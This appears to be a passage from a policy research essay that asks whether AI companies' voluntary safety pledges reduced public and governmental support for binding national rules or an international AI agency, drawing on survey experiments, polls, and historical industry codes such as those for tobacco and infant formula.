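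They also repeated the earlier scenario in which a whole industry joins. Support for regulation did not change significantly across the full sample, and it fell by less than two points among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information. Both teams questioned the same people more than once, so repeated questioning cannot explain why their results differ. The failed replication seriously weakens the claim that pledges displace voters' demand for regulation. It is weaker evidence about activists and officials, because Kim and colleagues studied only the general public.

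The small overall effects may combine larger effects in opposite directions. People who read about Walmart thought it less likely to oppose the regulations, and those who thought this were more supportive of regulating. But readers also tended to think that the insecticide problem was already being fixed, and people who believed that were less supportive. If people generally react this way, a pledge should displace a law most effectively when it convinces them that the problem is being fixed but not that the company would accept the law.

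Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, set out two rival predictions. A company's action could make a law look unnecessary, or it could alert people to a problem that needs one. In their two studies, announcing a change in corporate practice could raise support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political orientation. The type of law may explain part of the difference from the Stanford experiments. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the companies' own practices compulsory, while Malhotra's team asked about rules much stricter than anything the companies had offered. A person could consistently want every company to do what some already do and see less need for anything beyond that. An AI pledge could therefore increase support for a statute that copies it and reduce support for an international inspectorate.

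The experiment closest to an international question comes from Switzerland. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) surveyed 1,564 people in connection with a national referendum on whether the state should regulate what Swiss firms do in other countries. International institutions had issued non-binding codes of conduct on the subject. About 60% of respondents initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

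A second survey by the same team helps show what "credible" might mean. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, showed 1,941 Swiss citizens pairs of policies that combined voluntary business action with state oversight. People were more likely to support a policy if it included monitoring, transparency, and new legislation if the voluntary action failed. The survey measured which schemes people like, not which ones make them stop wanting a law, but the same features plausibly make a promise easier to believe. Kolcava and colleagues also mention that a majority of Swiss voters backed a rule for corporate supply chains, which failed because it did not also win a majority of the cantons.

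*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) tests a related fear, that people who do something good themselves will feel less need for a law. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, the researchers offered some participants the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. The offer did not reduce support for climate regulation, measured by voting intentions and political donations, and a replication in Britain gave similar results. The finding doesn't apply directly to company pledges, but it is another reason to doubt that voluntary action easily weakens voters' support for laws.

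### Membership and credibility of the AI pledges

Experiments suggest that a pledge is most likely to displace a law if nearly the whole industry joins and people believe the companies will keep their word. Whether nearly the whole industry joined the AI pledges depends on whether one considers the American industry or the global one. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* described the first signatories as "seven leading AI companies", so an American voter might well have thought that every important company had joined. Even the longer Seoul list did not include DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, so membership was less complete from the viewpoint of a diplomat considering a treaty than from that of a voter considering a national law.

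Kolcava's respondents would have found little in the White House text to make it credible, because it provided for neither monitoring nor new legislation if the companies failed to keep their commitments. The companies' later compliance also affects credibility, but in July 2023 people had only the announcement to judge by.

Three days after that announcement, Ipsos polled 1,000 American adults about it. *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) reports that large majorities supported the individual pledges, from 77% for security testing to 64% for building AI that addresses society's biggest challenges. But only 48% trusted tech companies to keep their commitment to develop AI responsibly, while 42% did not. 71% wanted Congress to turn the voluntary commitments into legal requirements.

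The 71% figure is the best evidence that the pledges did not satisfy the public, but Ipsos had no comparison group that was unaware of the pledges, so we can't tell whether support for a law would have been higher among people unaware of them. Ipsos also asked about an American law that copies the pledges, and Dana and Nadler found that corporate action could increase support for that kind of law. A person could support such a law and still feel less need for a treaty.

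People who had recently used an AI chat program made up 15% of the sample, and 63% of them had heard about the pledges, compared with 26% of everyone else. They were more likely than others to trust the companies to keep their word (67%), but also more likely to want the pledges made law (80%). If knowing about the pledges and trusting the companies made people content with self-regulation, these users should have been less likely to want a law. However, AI users differ from other people in many ways, any of which might explain the result.

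Only 32% of Americans knew about the White House announcement. In an experiment, everyone in the treatment group hears about the pledge, so experiments overstate how much a real announcement can change public opinion. If the AI pledges had lowered support for binding rules by 10 points among those who heard about them, a large effect by the standards of Kim and colleagues, national support would have fallen by about 3 points, less than the poll's margin of error. An ordinary poll could easily miss a displacement effect that small, and the effect would probably not change many legislators' minds.

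The most relevant experiments on AI do not mention company pledges. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They showed each respondent pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and randomly varied whether the proposals favoured safety or innovation, put governments or tech companies in charge, and set national or international rules. Respondents' preference for safety over innovation was the strongest, at 12 percentage points. Their preference for government over company authority was only about a quarter as large. It held in China, Germany, the UK and the US, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

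This experiment shows that people in the countries with the largest AI developers prefer public rules to private ones when they must choose. It does not show whether an existing private scheme weakens their wish for public rules. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when respondents rated each proposal separately, so it seems many people would accept company-led rules if offered them.

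*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effects on the environment made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulating AI. A safety pledge also reassures people, so it could plausibly reduce support for regulation too, although people may find a company's promise less convincing than a statement about what the technology does.

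If AI companies' pledges have weakened voters' demand for binding rules, they more likely did so by making the danger seem smaller or already under control than by increasing trust in the companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between trust in tech firms and support for regulating AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 American survey, the association depended on whether the analysis controlled for perceived risk. Similarly, Coca-Cola's pledges improved the company's image without making people less willing to regulate it.

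### Polls before and after the pledges

Axios' widely quoted *Exclusive poll* reported in August 2023 that 82% of American voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, and that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it while 14% did not. YouGov interviewed the 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July, and the White House announced its voluntary commitments on the 21st, so only people who answered on the last day could have heard of them. The poll is therefore a baseline, showing that most voters already distrusted self-regulation before the best-known example of it existed.

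The same caution applies to Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023), which reports a poll conducted in mid-June but published on 27 July. In that poll, 83% did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly and only 15% did. The gap between that 15% and the 48% in the later Ipsos poll does not show that the pledges tripled trust in the industry, because the later question was about upholding a commitment and Ipsos used a different kind of sample. The June poll also found that 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, so people who distrust the companies do not necessarily expect much from public rules.

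Several of the polls come from advocacy groups with a stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the YouGov poll, campaigns for policies against extreme AI risks. Its *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* describes part of its mission as being to "pressure lawmakers to take action". In *Nationwide Survey Toplines May 2023* (2023), from the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, 41% of 1,208 registered voters wanted Congress to be the driving force behind AI rules and 20% wanted tech companies to be. However, the option for Congress described it as representing the public interest and contrasted this with "the profit motives of technology companies", while the option for companies mentioned their expertise. Such wording can move a result by several points, though probably not by enough to reverse a two-to-one margin.

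The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, three years after the pledges, and found that they still favoured binding rules. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Support for required review was lower, at 50%, among voters aged 18 to 34. The institute published the full wording and says that it set most options against their strongest objection, which is better practice than the 2023 question about Congress. However, the participants came from opt-in online panels, and the sponsor had an interest in the outcome.

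Organisations without that interest found similar attitudes. In June 2026, the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. It found that 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% did not know enough to judge (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The question was about proposed laws, not pledges, but people who distrust a company's motives for proposing a law are unlikely to find its voluntary promises very reassuring. The university-based Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

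None of this establishes a trend, because the questions differ. Polls that repeat the same questions are better evidence. YouGov's *Americans prefer more regulation of major industries* repeated questions from 2023 during the 2024 presidential campaign and found more support for regulating AI. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports responses to the same questions in March 2024 and in July and August 2025.

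| Proposal | March 2024 | July–August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government test before companies can use AI for life-changing decisions | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of such systems already in use | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure of how companies trained them, if the government asks | 72% | 74% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| Labels on deepfakes that people share publicly | 83% | 80% |
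| Treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it | 81% | 74% |

The Seoul commitments came between the two surveys. Support for the domestic rules hardly changed, while support for the treaty fell by 7 points. This is weak evidence that the pledges displaced support for international rules but not national ones. The commitments were about frontier models, not weapons that fire without human control, so they would have given voters little reason to change their minds about this treaty. The surveys also covered different groups, registered voters in the first and all adults in the second.

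### Support for an international body

Pollsters have asked about a general international AI agency far less often than about national rules. The clearest example is a March 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2024). The survey described an IAEA-style agency for all large-scale AI projects, and a majority favoured the US working to establish it. This was eight months after the White House pledges, so if the pledges reduced demand for an agency, most voters still supported one.

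The Maryland researchers, however, give people a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before asking for a decision, and experts from both sides check the material. They therefore learn what people think after considering a subject, not what people would demand of their representatives unprompted. The briefing also named Guterres and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as supporters of an agency. Hearing that a company leader wanted one may have made it seem more feasible, as with the shoppers' giant in Kim's experiment.

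*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025 without briefing the participants. Asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, respondents gave "none of the above" more often than any other single answer. Among respondents who chose some form of governance, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, ahead of both private firms and the US government alone. Yet 72% of all respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten.

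Respondents who cared more about oversight leaned further towards an international answer. For each extra point they gave to the importance of monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, and the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. The respondents most concerned with oversight therefore do not seem to regard company management as a substitute for an international body. However, the question was about who should run the systems, so choosing a multinational partnership is closer to supporting a joint laboratory than to supporting an agency that inspects private ones.

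In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. This need not contradict the Maryland result, since someone can favour an agency and still be indifferent when the alternative is an equally strict national law. But a treaty on frontier AI would need the United States and China more than any other countries, and respondents in neither country preferred international rules. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, and the preference for international rules was strongest for war.

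The AI Policy Institute's polls give a similar impression. In July 2023, 60% of voters wanted international regulation of military AI like that for nuclear weapons. In June 2026, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. Of the fifteen measures for which the institute compared the parties, this one had the least support among both Democrats and Republicans. Coordinating with allies would also be much weaker than a treaty that included China. These results fit the view that the pledges made little difference, because American demand for an international body was broad but rather shallow both before and after them.

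### Opinion, effort and responsibility

The pledges could have lowered political demand for binding rules even if they changed no voter's mind. Answering a poll takes little effort, whereas campaigning for a treaty takes money, staff and years of work. A group might still support a treaty but spend its only research budget on checking whether companies keep their promises. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence on whether pledges lead activists to campaign against firms instead of for laws, or make firms more credible when they lobby regulators directly. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute itself described AI as less salient than other political issues, which would have left officials fairly free to ignore majority opinion in polls.

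The Swiss research suggests another way pressure on governments could fall while public opinion stays the same. Kolcava and colleagues found that people held parliament somewhat less responsible for a policy's results when businesses and other groups had helped design it. Something similar could happen when a government negotiates a pledge with companies. Voters might want a law as much as before, but blame the companies more and the government less if things go wrong, so officials would have less reason to act.

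There is little evidence about officials and organised groups. The main reason to expect displacement among them is still the Stanford experiments, which were about the environment. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected local officials in spring 2022 and a similar number in May and June 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the largest increase among Republicans (43% to 68%). The second wave ended shortly before the White House announcement, so it shows that these officials' support for regulation was high and rising just before the pledges. A third wave in late 2023 could have shown whether the rise continued, but little about treaties, which local officials do not negotiate.

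On the day of the White House announcement, EPIC (2023), an American privacy group, welcomed the administration's efforts but said that voluntary commitments were "not enough" and called for enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators. It did not mention an international institution.

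## Industry codes offered while treaties were under negotiation

A pledge could stop a treaty only if diplomats and ministers lost interest in the treaty, and surveys provide little evidence about these officials. The history of other industries provides more. Tobacco companies, multinational corporations and infant formula makers all had voluntary codes while governments were negotiating an international text on the same subject. If pledges displace binding institutions, some of those governments should have cited the voluntary code as a reason to weaken or drop the text.

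### Tobacco marketing standards and the WHO convention

In May 1999 the 191 member states of the World Health Organization voted unanimously to negotiate a tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. That year British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International began Project Cerberus, a joint plan for a worldwide system of voluntary regulation that governments could accept instead. Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz (2008) write in *Project Cerberus* that the companies wanted a global code audited by an independent body, and wanted to focus attention on preventing young people from smoking. The companies had dropped the audit body by the time they announced their International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards in September 2001, about two months before a round of treaty talks in Geneva.

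Accounts of the offer differ. BBC News' *Tobacco firms plan advertising limits* (2001) reported that the three companies would stop all television and radio advertising and have the standards in place by the end of 2002. WHO's *Member states need to take action against tobacco advertising* (2001) described a promise not to direct marketing at non-smokers, particularly the young, and criticized the proposal for reopening debate about broadcast advertising, which many countries already considered unacceptable. WHO's main objection was that advertising cannot reach 19-year-olds without also reaching 17-year-olds, so a campaign for adult smokers also reaches children.

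The evidence of motive is unusually good because litigation in the United States made the companies' internal papers public. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, reviewed more than 4,500 of these documents and analysed 1,366 in detail. They found that the treaty alarmed the companies from the beginning and that they worked on many fronts to weaken or delay it. Their social responsibility programmes were meant partly to avoid strong, binding legislation by presenting self-regulation as an effective alternative, and also to raise the companies' profile and help them gain access to policymakers. Philip Morris publicly presented itself as broadly sympathetic to the convention but privately looked for third parties who could oppose it more aggressively than the company could.

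Observers at the time suspected the same motive. *Tobacco industry tactics for resisting public policy on health*, by Saloojee and Dagli, also drew on internal company papers and had already listed voluntary codes among the industry's ways of pre-empting strong legislation. WHO quoted analysts at the bank Credit Suisse First Boston, who thought the multinationals might be trying to counter WHO's proposals. The analysts also noted that many countries already had stricter laws than the new standards.

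The models of pre-emptive self-regulation suggest that companies rarely benefit from a pledge meant to head off a treaty, because the treaty is so unlikely. But once 191 states had agreed to negotiate the tobacco convention, tobacco companies had good reason to think it might be adopted.

Officials cited the standards as something for governments to resist. Gro Harlem Brundtland, WHO's director-general, said, "We have seen no evidence that tobacco companies are capable of self-regulation." Her colleague Derek Yach told the broadcaster Swissinfo that the companies were trying to undermine governments' confidence in the negotiations and confuse policymakers about the alternatives (*Talks resume on tobacco control treaty*). Campaigners also responded quickly, and in October 2001 *Fatal Deception* (Saloojee and Hammond, 2001) urged governments to reject the offer and write effective marketing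 rules into the convention.

WHO had a stake in its own treaty, so its officials' public statements do not prove that the offer failed to influence national delegations. The company papers are better evidence. Weishaar and colleagues found no indication in them that social responsibility programmes and voluntary measures had a substantive effect on the international talks. But the papers have gaps. BAT was the source of 84 of the 119 documents the team cited, and a BAT employee would not necessarily have known why a foreign delegate changed position.

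The companies seem to have had more success working through friendly governments. They came to regard Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia as their most useful allies, and Russia and Turkey opposed giving the convention precedence over trade agreements. *Tobacco Treaty Negotiations Make Progress Despite Continued U.S. Efforts*, a statement by Wilkenfeld (2001) for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, says the United States also tried to weaken provisions on advertising and consumer protection. Wilkenfeld was more encouraged by delegations from Africa, Asia and the Middle East, regions the industry was then targeting as markets.

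The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the convention unanimously on 21 May 2003, and it gained 168 signatories (*Fighting Tobacco Smoking*). The treaty commits its parties to a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow, which is much more than the companies had offered. The standards did not displace the treaty, though that was their purpose. The case also shows why one should not infer an effect from a motive, even a well-documented one.

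Voluntary measures may have worked better within individual countries. In Lebanon in 2000, while officials discussed an advertising ban, an executive of the advertising agency Leo Burnett helped plan informal approaches to the health ministry. The industry would decide which marketing practices it could give up, preferably voluntarily, and keep a list of "reasonable concessions" ready in case legislation looked likely. The hope was to "put the matter to bed" for many years (*The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*). This plan closely matches what economists call pre-emptive self-regulation.

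Weishaar and colleagues describe similar efforts elsewhere. The companies encouraged economic and trade ministries to take part in tobacco policy, hoping they would favour voluntary agreements over the convention. The companies believed this had worked in Britain, Germany and Japan, though they may have overstated their success. In Argentina, the industry successfully lobbied for two resolutions that prevented the country from signing any treaty regulating local tobacco production and consumption. Argentina signed the convention in September 2003 anyway, but had still not ratified it nine years later. A treaty depends on ratification and national laws, so pre-emptive measures within countries can weaken it even after every delegation has voted for it.

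### The UN code of conduct for transnational corporations

The United Nations began work on a code for multinational companies after a scandal over the American company ITT's interference in Chilean politics. In 1972 Chile's president, Salvador Allende, asked the General Assembly to check the power of such firms, and in 1974 the Assembly called for an international code of conduct. In *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, Sauvant (2014), who worked on the subject at the UN for many years, attributes much of the momentum to developing countries, which had recently won independence and were discovering their bargaining power. Rich countries had strong reservations about the 1974 resolutions, but some thought a code that every country supported would blunt criticism of their companies.

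The International Chamber of Commerce had already published voluntary guidelines in 1972 on investment, ownership, finance, taxation, labour and technology. Sauvant writes that business recognised it needed to react, and that the guidelines also showed the UN's negotiators what companies were prepared to accept. This account is weaker evidence of motive than a company memo about stopping a treaty. A business group might publish guidelines to prevent stricter rules, to influence their content, to answer its critics, or for several of these reasons at once.

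In 1976 the governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a declaration on investment that included voluntary guidelines for multinationals. These came from governments rather than industry, but they too gave opponents of the UN code an alternative. Both sets of guidelines existed before negotiators began drafting the UN code in the late 1970s. Neither satisfied the developing countries, which kept negotiating for more than a decade.

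By 1990 agreement seemed close, but Collins's *Codifying Corporate Accountability* (1990) described the United States as now the main obstacle, even though it had proposed an international agreement on foreign investment in 1948 and Henry Kissinger had advocated rules in the 1970s. The United Nations' *Progress made in the work on the code of conduct* (1991) records another round of intensive consultations and a new draft. In 1992, however, the UN dismantled the centre that serviced the negotiations, as Uzair Khan notes in a history of the UN's dealings with business, and the talks ended without agreement in 1993.

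*Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), sets that failure in a period when countries were liberalising their rules on foreign investment. This plausibly explains why developing countries lost interest, since a government that wanted to attract multinationals had less use for a code to control them. Sauvant adds that, from the start, governments that favoured regulation at the UN went on admitting foreign investors at home.

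The voluntary guidelines may still have contributed. A rich country that disliked the UN draft could point to the OECD text and say that rules for multinationals already existed. But establishing displacement would require delegates to have given this as their reason for abandoning the UN code, and Collins and IHRB both emphasise other factors. In a student thesis comparing three codes from the 1970s, Bofinger argues that such codes were mainly a way for rich governments and international organisations to gain legitimacy. If that is true of the OECD guidelines, they come close to Dimitrov's empty institutions. But an organisation may promote its own code to gain legitimacy, compliance or both, so promotion alone does not show that legitimacy was the main aim.

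The Global Compact, the UN's best-known voluntary scheme, was launched in 2000, after the first attempt at binding rules had failed, so it cannot have caused that failure. Companies that join endorse a short list of principles and report on their progress. Like President Clinton's voluntary climate programme, the Compact could at most have made a second attempt at binding rules less likely.

It is also uncertain how binding the abandoned code would have been. Collins described the draft in 1990 as a set of guidelines, so the alternative to the OECD's soft law may have been another soft-law text, with wider membership and more support from poor countries. This makes the case a weaker test of whether pledges displace treaties than its reputation suggests.

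### Infant formula

In 1974 the World Health Assembly linked a decline in breastfeeding partly to manufactured substitutes and urged countries to review how companies promoted baby foods and to introduce advertising codes and legislation where necessary, according to the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN). A year later, manufacturers met in Zurich, formed the International Council of Infant Food Industries and issued a code of ethics. *The Infant Formula Controversy*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, attributes the meeting to growing concern about formula's effects on nutrition in poor countries. It says the code affirmed that breastfeeding was superior whenever possible and stressed that mothers should know how to prepare formula hygienically.

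The timing is consistent with an attempt to keep governments from legislating, but also with a response to criticism. There is no archive of formula makers' papers on the scale of the tobacco archive, so their motive is much less certain.

The manufacturers' own code did not persuade officials that the problem was solved. In October 1979, when that code was four years old, WHO and UNICEF brought governments, campaigners and manufacturers together in Geneva, and the meeting recommended an international marketing code. The World Health Assembly endorsed the recommendation in May 1980. WHO then asked member states and everyone represented at the Geneva meeting to comment on successive drafts (WHO's *International Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes*), so the manufacturers could influence the text directly.

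On 21 May 1981 the Assembly adopted the fourth draft, and only the United States voted against it. The vote caused serious discord within the US government, and officials resigned, according to Alive & Thrive's *After decades of advocacy, the Code provided new tools to protect breastfeeding*. Six groups at the 1979 meeting had founded IBFAN, which became a major advocate for the code. It monitors companies' violations and trains policymakers to implement the code, often with WHO and UNICEF. IBFAN campaigned for laws as well as monitoring companies, whereas one worry about pledges is that activists will only monitor. However, IBFAN had an official code to monitor companies against, as well as the industry's.

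Governments adopted the international code despite the industry's own code, but they did not make it binding. WHO's *International Code of Marketing of Breast Milk Substitutes* describes its articles as "recommended as a basis for action". The Assembly's resolution used stronger language, calling the code a minimum requirement that all member states should implement in full. WHO can adopt regulations on certain subjects that bind members unless they opt out, but the Assembly did not use that power here.

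The manufacturers' self-regulation may have helped to produce this weaker form, since governments that already expected companies to cooperate would have had less reason to insist on a legal duty. But the governments may simply have wanted to keep control of their own laws, or hoped to win over the United States. The overlap between the two codes also does not show whether the first was groundwork for the second. Both promote breastfeeding and proper information, but any public health official would have included those in a marketing code.

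### Responsible Care in the American chemical industry

A domestic programme offers better evidence on how companies behave after joining a scheme without penalties. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

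Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which included more than 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no requirement for outside verification. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements.

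Lenox told his university's newspaper that, in a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, members reduced pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, after allowing for plant size and type of product (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). This does not show that joining made companies worse, since those with poor prospects of improvement may have been keener to join. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Without them, a company can use membership to disguise a poor record, or appear to adopt a programme without making the effort.

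Responsible Care did not prevent legislation. The association developed it at about the time Congress was considering changes to the Clean Air Act, and Congress went on to require companies to list their hazardous chemicals, plan for possible catastrophes and write accident prevention plans. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies* that these duties had much in common with the voluntary programme. The industry's work may have laid the groundwork for the law, or the industry and Congress may have drawn on the same ideas about how to run a safe plant. Congress acted long before researchers could tell whether members were keeping their promises.

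### Why the outcomes differed

None of the three international cases clearly shows a voluntary code stopping a binding text. The UN code comes closest, because negotiations on it failed while voluntary guidelines remained in place.

| | Tobacco convention | UN code for multinationals | Infant formula code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary alternative | Marketing standards, 2001 | Business guidelines, 1972; OECD guidelines, 1976 | Manufacturers' code, 1975 |
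| Mandate to negotiate | Unanimous, 1999 | 1974, over rich countries' reservations | 1980 |
| Support among states | Broad, especially in developing countries | Broad at first, weaker by 1990 | Nearly universal |
| Officials' view of the industry at the end | Deep distrust | More welcoming, as countries sought investment | Critical, but willing to consult |
| Outcome | Binding treaty, 2003 | Abandoned by 1993 | Non-binding code, 1981 |

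A mandate to negotiate probably helps a treaty succeed, but it cannot by itself explain why two of the three negotiations succeeded, because all three had one. Once governments have agreed to write a treaty, companies must persuade them to abandon work in progress, and the officials doing that work have budgets, deadlines and reputations that depend on finishing it. WHO met its 2003 target for completing the tobacco convention. If governments have not agreed to negotiate, a pledge only has to leave them content to do nothing. The situation in July 2023 was closer to this, since no intergovernmental body had a mandate to negotiate limits on frontier AI models.

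The tobacco convention and the UN code differed more sharply in who wanted them and whether that support lasted. *Redressing the Corporate Cultivation of Consumption* notes that coalitions of WHO members formed quickly behind the tobacco convention. Yach told Swissinfo that most countries, particularly in the developing world, wanted a treaty that would make a real difference, while the multinationals' home countries had been slower to act against smoking. The coalition for the UN code had looked just as strong in 1974, but its members' economic interests changed during the negotiations.

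A determined majority of states would probably have less power in AI negotiations than it had in those over tobacco. Any country can restrict cigarette advertising on its own territory, and the tobacco convention works for its parties although the United States has never ratified it. A treaty to limit the training of frontier models would achieve little without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Other states could still refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, as Trager's group proposed, but they would have to give up useful products.

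Distrust is harder to assess because it helps create voluntary codes. Nash, writing about American trade associations, found that environmental codes emerged only in industries that citizens and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Distrust seems to matter when officials still feel it after the companies have made their offer. WHO officials still distrusted the tobacco companies, with good reason. An internal enquiry had found that the companies were working together to thwart tobacco control, and in May 2001, four months before they announced their standards, the World Health Assembly asked for information about their efforts to derail the treaty. By contrast, the anger over ITT and Chile was more than twenty years old when the UN talks collapsed.

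Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. The cases are also well known partly because governments got far enough to negotiate in public. If a voluntary code ever satisfied governments before they agreed to start work on a treaty, it left historians no failed draft to study and perhaps no reason to look. The three cases are therefore least informative about whether voluntary codes displace treaties at that early stage, which is when the AI companies made their pledges.

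Officials also knew far more about cigarettes in 2001 than anyone knew about advanced AI in 2023. WHO could cite an estimated 4.2 million tobacco deaths in a single year, voluntary advertising codes that had failed in the United States, Canada and Britain, and countries that had replaced such codes with legal bans. A government considering the White House pledges had no comparable record of harm from frontier models, and no earlier failed AI safety pledge to give it reason to distrust the new ones.

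## What governments said and did in 2023 and 2024

A company pledge displaces an international institution only if a government is considering the institution and drops or weakens the proposal because of the pledge. Official documents are good evidence of what governments proposed and when, but weaker evidence of why officials changed their minds, since a minister who loses interest in a treaty rarely writes down the reason. If the documents show that a government opposed binding rules before July 2023, the pledges did not cause its opposition, although they may have made it easier to defend.

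### Support for an agency, but no draft treaty

By the middle of 2023, no government seems to have proposed a draft treaty for an AI agency to other governments or asked the UN to start negotiating one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had welcomed some member states' calls for a UN body but did not name those states. He then appointed a board to report by the end of the year on options for global AI governance, the Associated Press reported on the day of the White House announcement.

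Two governments went a little further than praise. British newspapers reported in June 2023 that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hoped to bring a global AI watchdog to London, but he published no plan for one. In October, China's Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The White House pledges three months earlier had evidently not ended Chinese interest in an institution. But China offered only to talk, so other states had no text to accept or reject.

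Pledges therefore cannot have made officials withdraw a proposal for an agency, but they could have discouraged officials from making one. The best available clue to whether this happened is how officials talked about the pledges, especially whether they treated them as a solution or as a reason to wait.

### From the White House to the G7

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration described its international aims in two slightly different ways. In a White House fact sheet, it mentioned discussions with the UN and its members and promised "a strong international framework to govern the development and use of AI", which could have included a treaty. In the document that set out the companies' pledges, it promised a code of conduct.

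Three days later Blinken and Raimondo, the secretaries of state and commerce, made clear in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that they had the second in mind. They planned to "expand and internationalise these commitments" through the G7's Hiroshima process, which they thought could lead to a code of conduct for companies and governments and to "common regulatory principles for states". They mentioned the UN only in connection with inclusivity and its development goals. They called the pledges a starting point for limiting near-term risks, and promised to work with other governments on a shared understanding of longer-term risks, which had prompted most of the proposals for an agency.

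Two cabinet members were thus proposing to spread company promises around the world just when others were calling for an agency. The American preference for a voluntary code was older than the pledges, which weakens the impression that the pledges displaced an agency. On 31 May 2023, at a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, American and European officials announced plans for a voluntary AI code of conduct, because the EU's AI Act would take years to apply and they wanted something in the meantime. The G7 had started the Hiroshima process earlier that month.

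On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), directing the secretary of state to lead efforts towards a strong international framework for AI. One method was "encouraging international allies and partners to support voluntary commitments similar to those" that American companies had made. The same sentence also called for "common regulatory and other accountability principles for foreign nations".

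This passage is probably the best evidence from these two years that voluntary commitments displaced binding institutions, because it made spreading such commitments an aim of American diplomacy. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, cite it as an example of governance by consensus, which relies on reputation and shared norms. They warn that such commitments may let companies signal safety while delivering little. However, the order did not tell diplomats to offer pledges in place of a treaty, and they had no frontier AI treaty to decline. The instruction also had only about fifteen months to take effect before President Trump revoked the order (Federal Register, 2025).

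The G7 published its code of conduct on the same day as the executive order. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, and most resemble the White House pledges, including those on testing and on labels for AI-generated content. The G7 added work on international technical standards and protection for personal data and intellectual property. The code is voluntary, and its drafters left monitoring for later.

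The pledges therefore did lay groundwork for international measures, but these were also non-binding. The G7 asked organisations to follow its code while governments developed more lasting and detailed rules, presenting voluntary action as an interim stage, much as the White House had. The G7 set no date for the next stage, and neither did OpenAI's proposal of May 2023.

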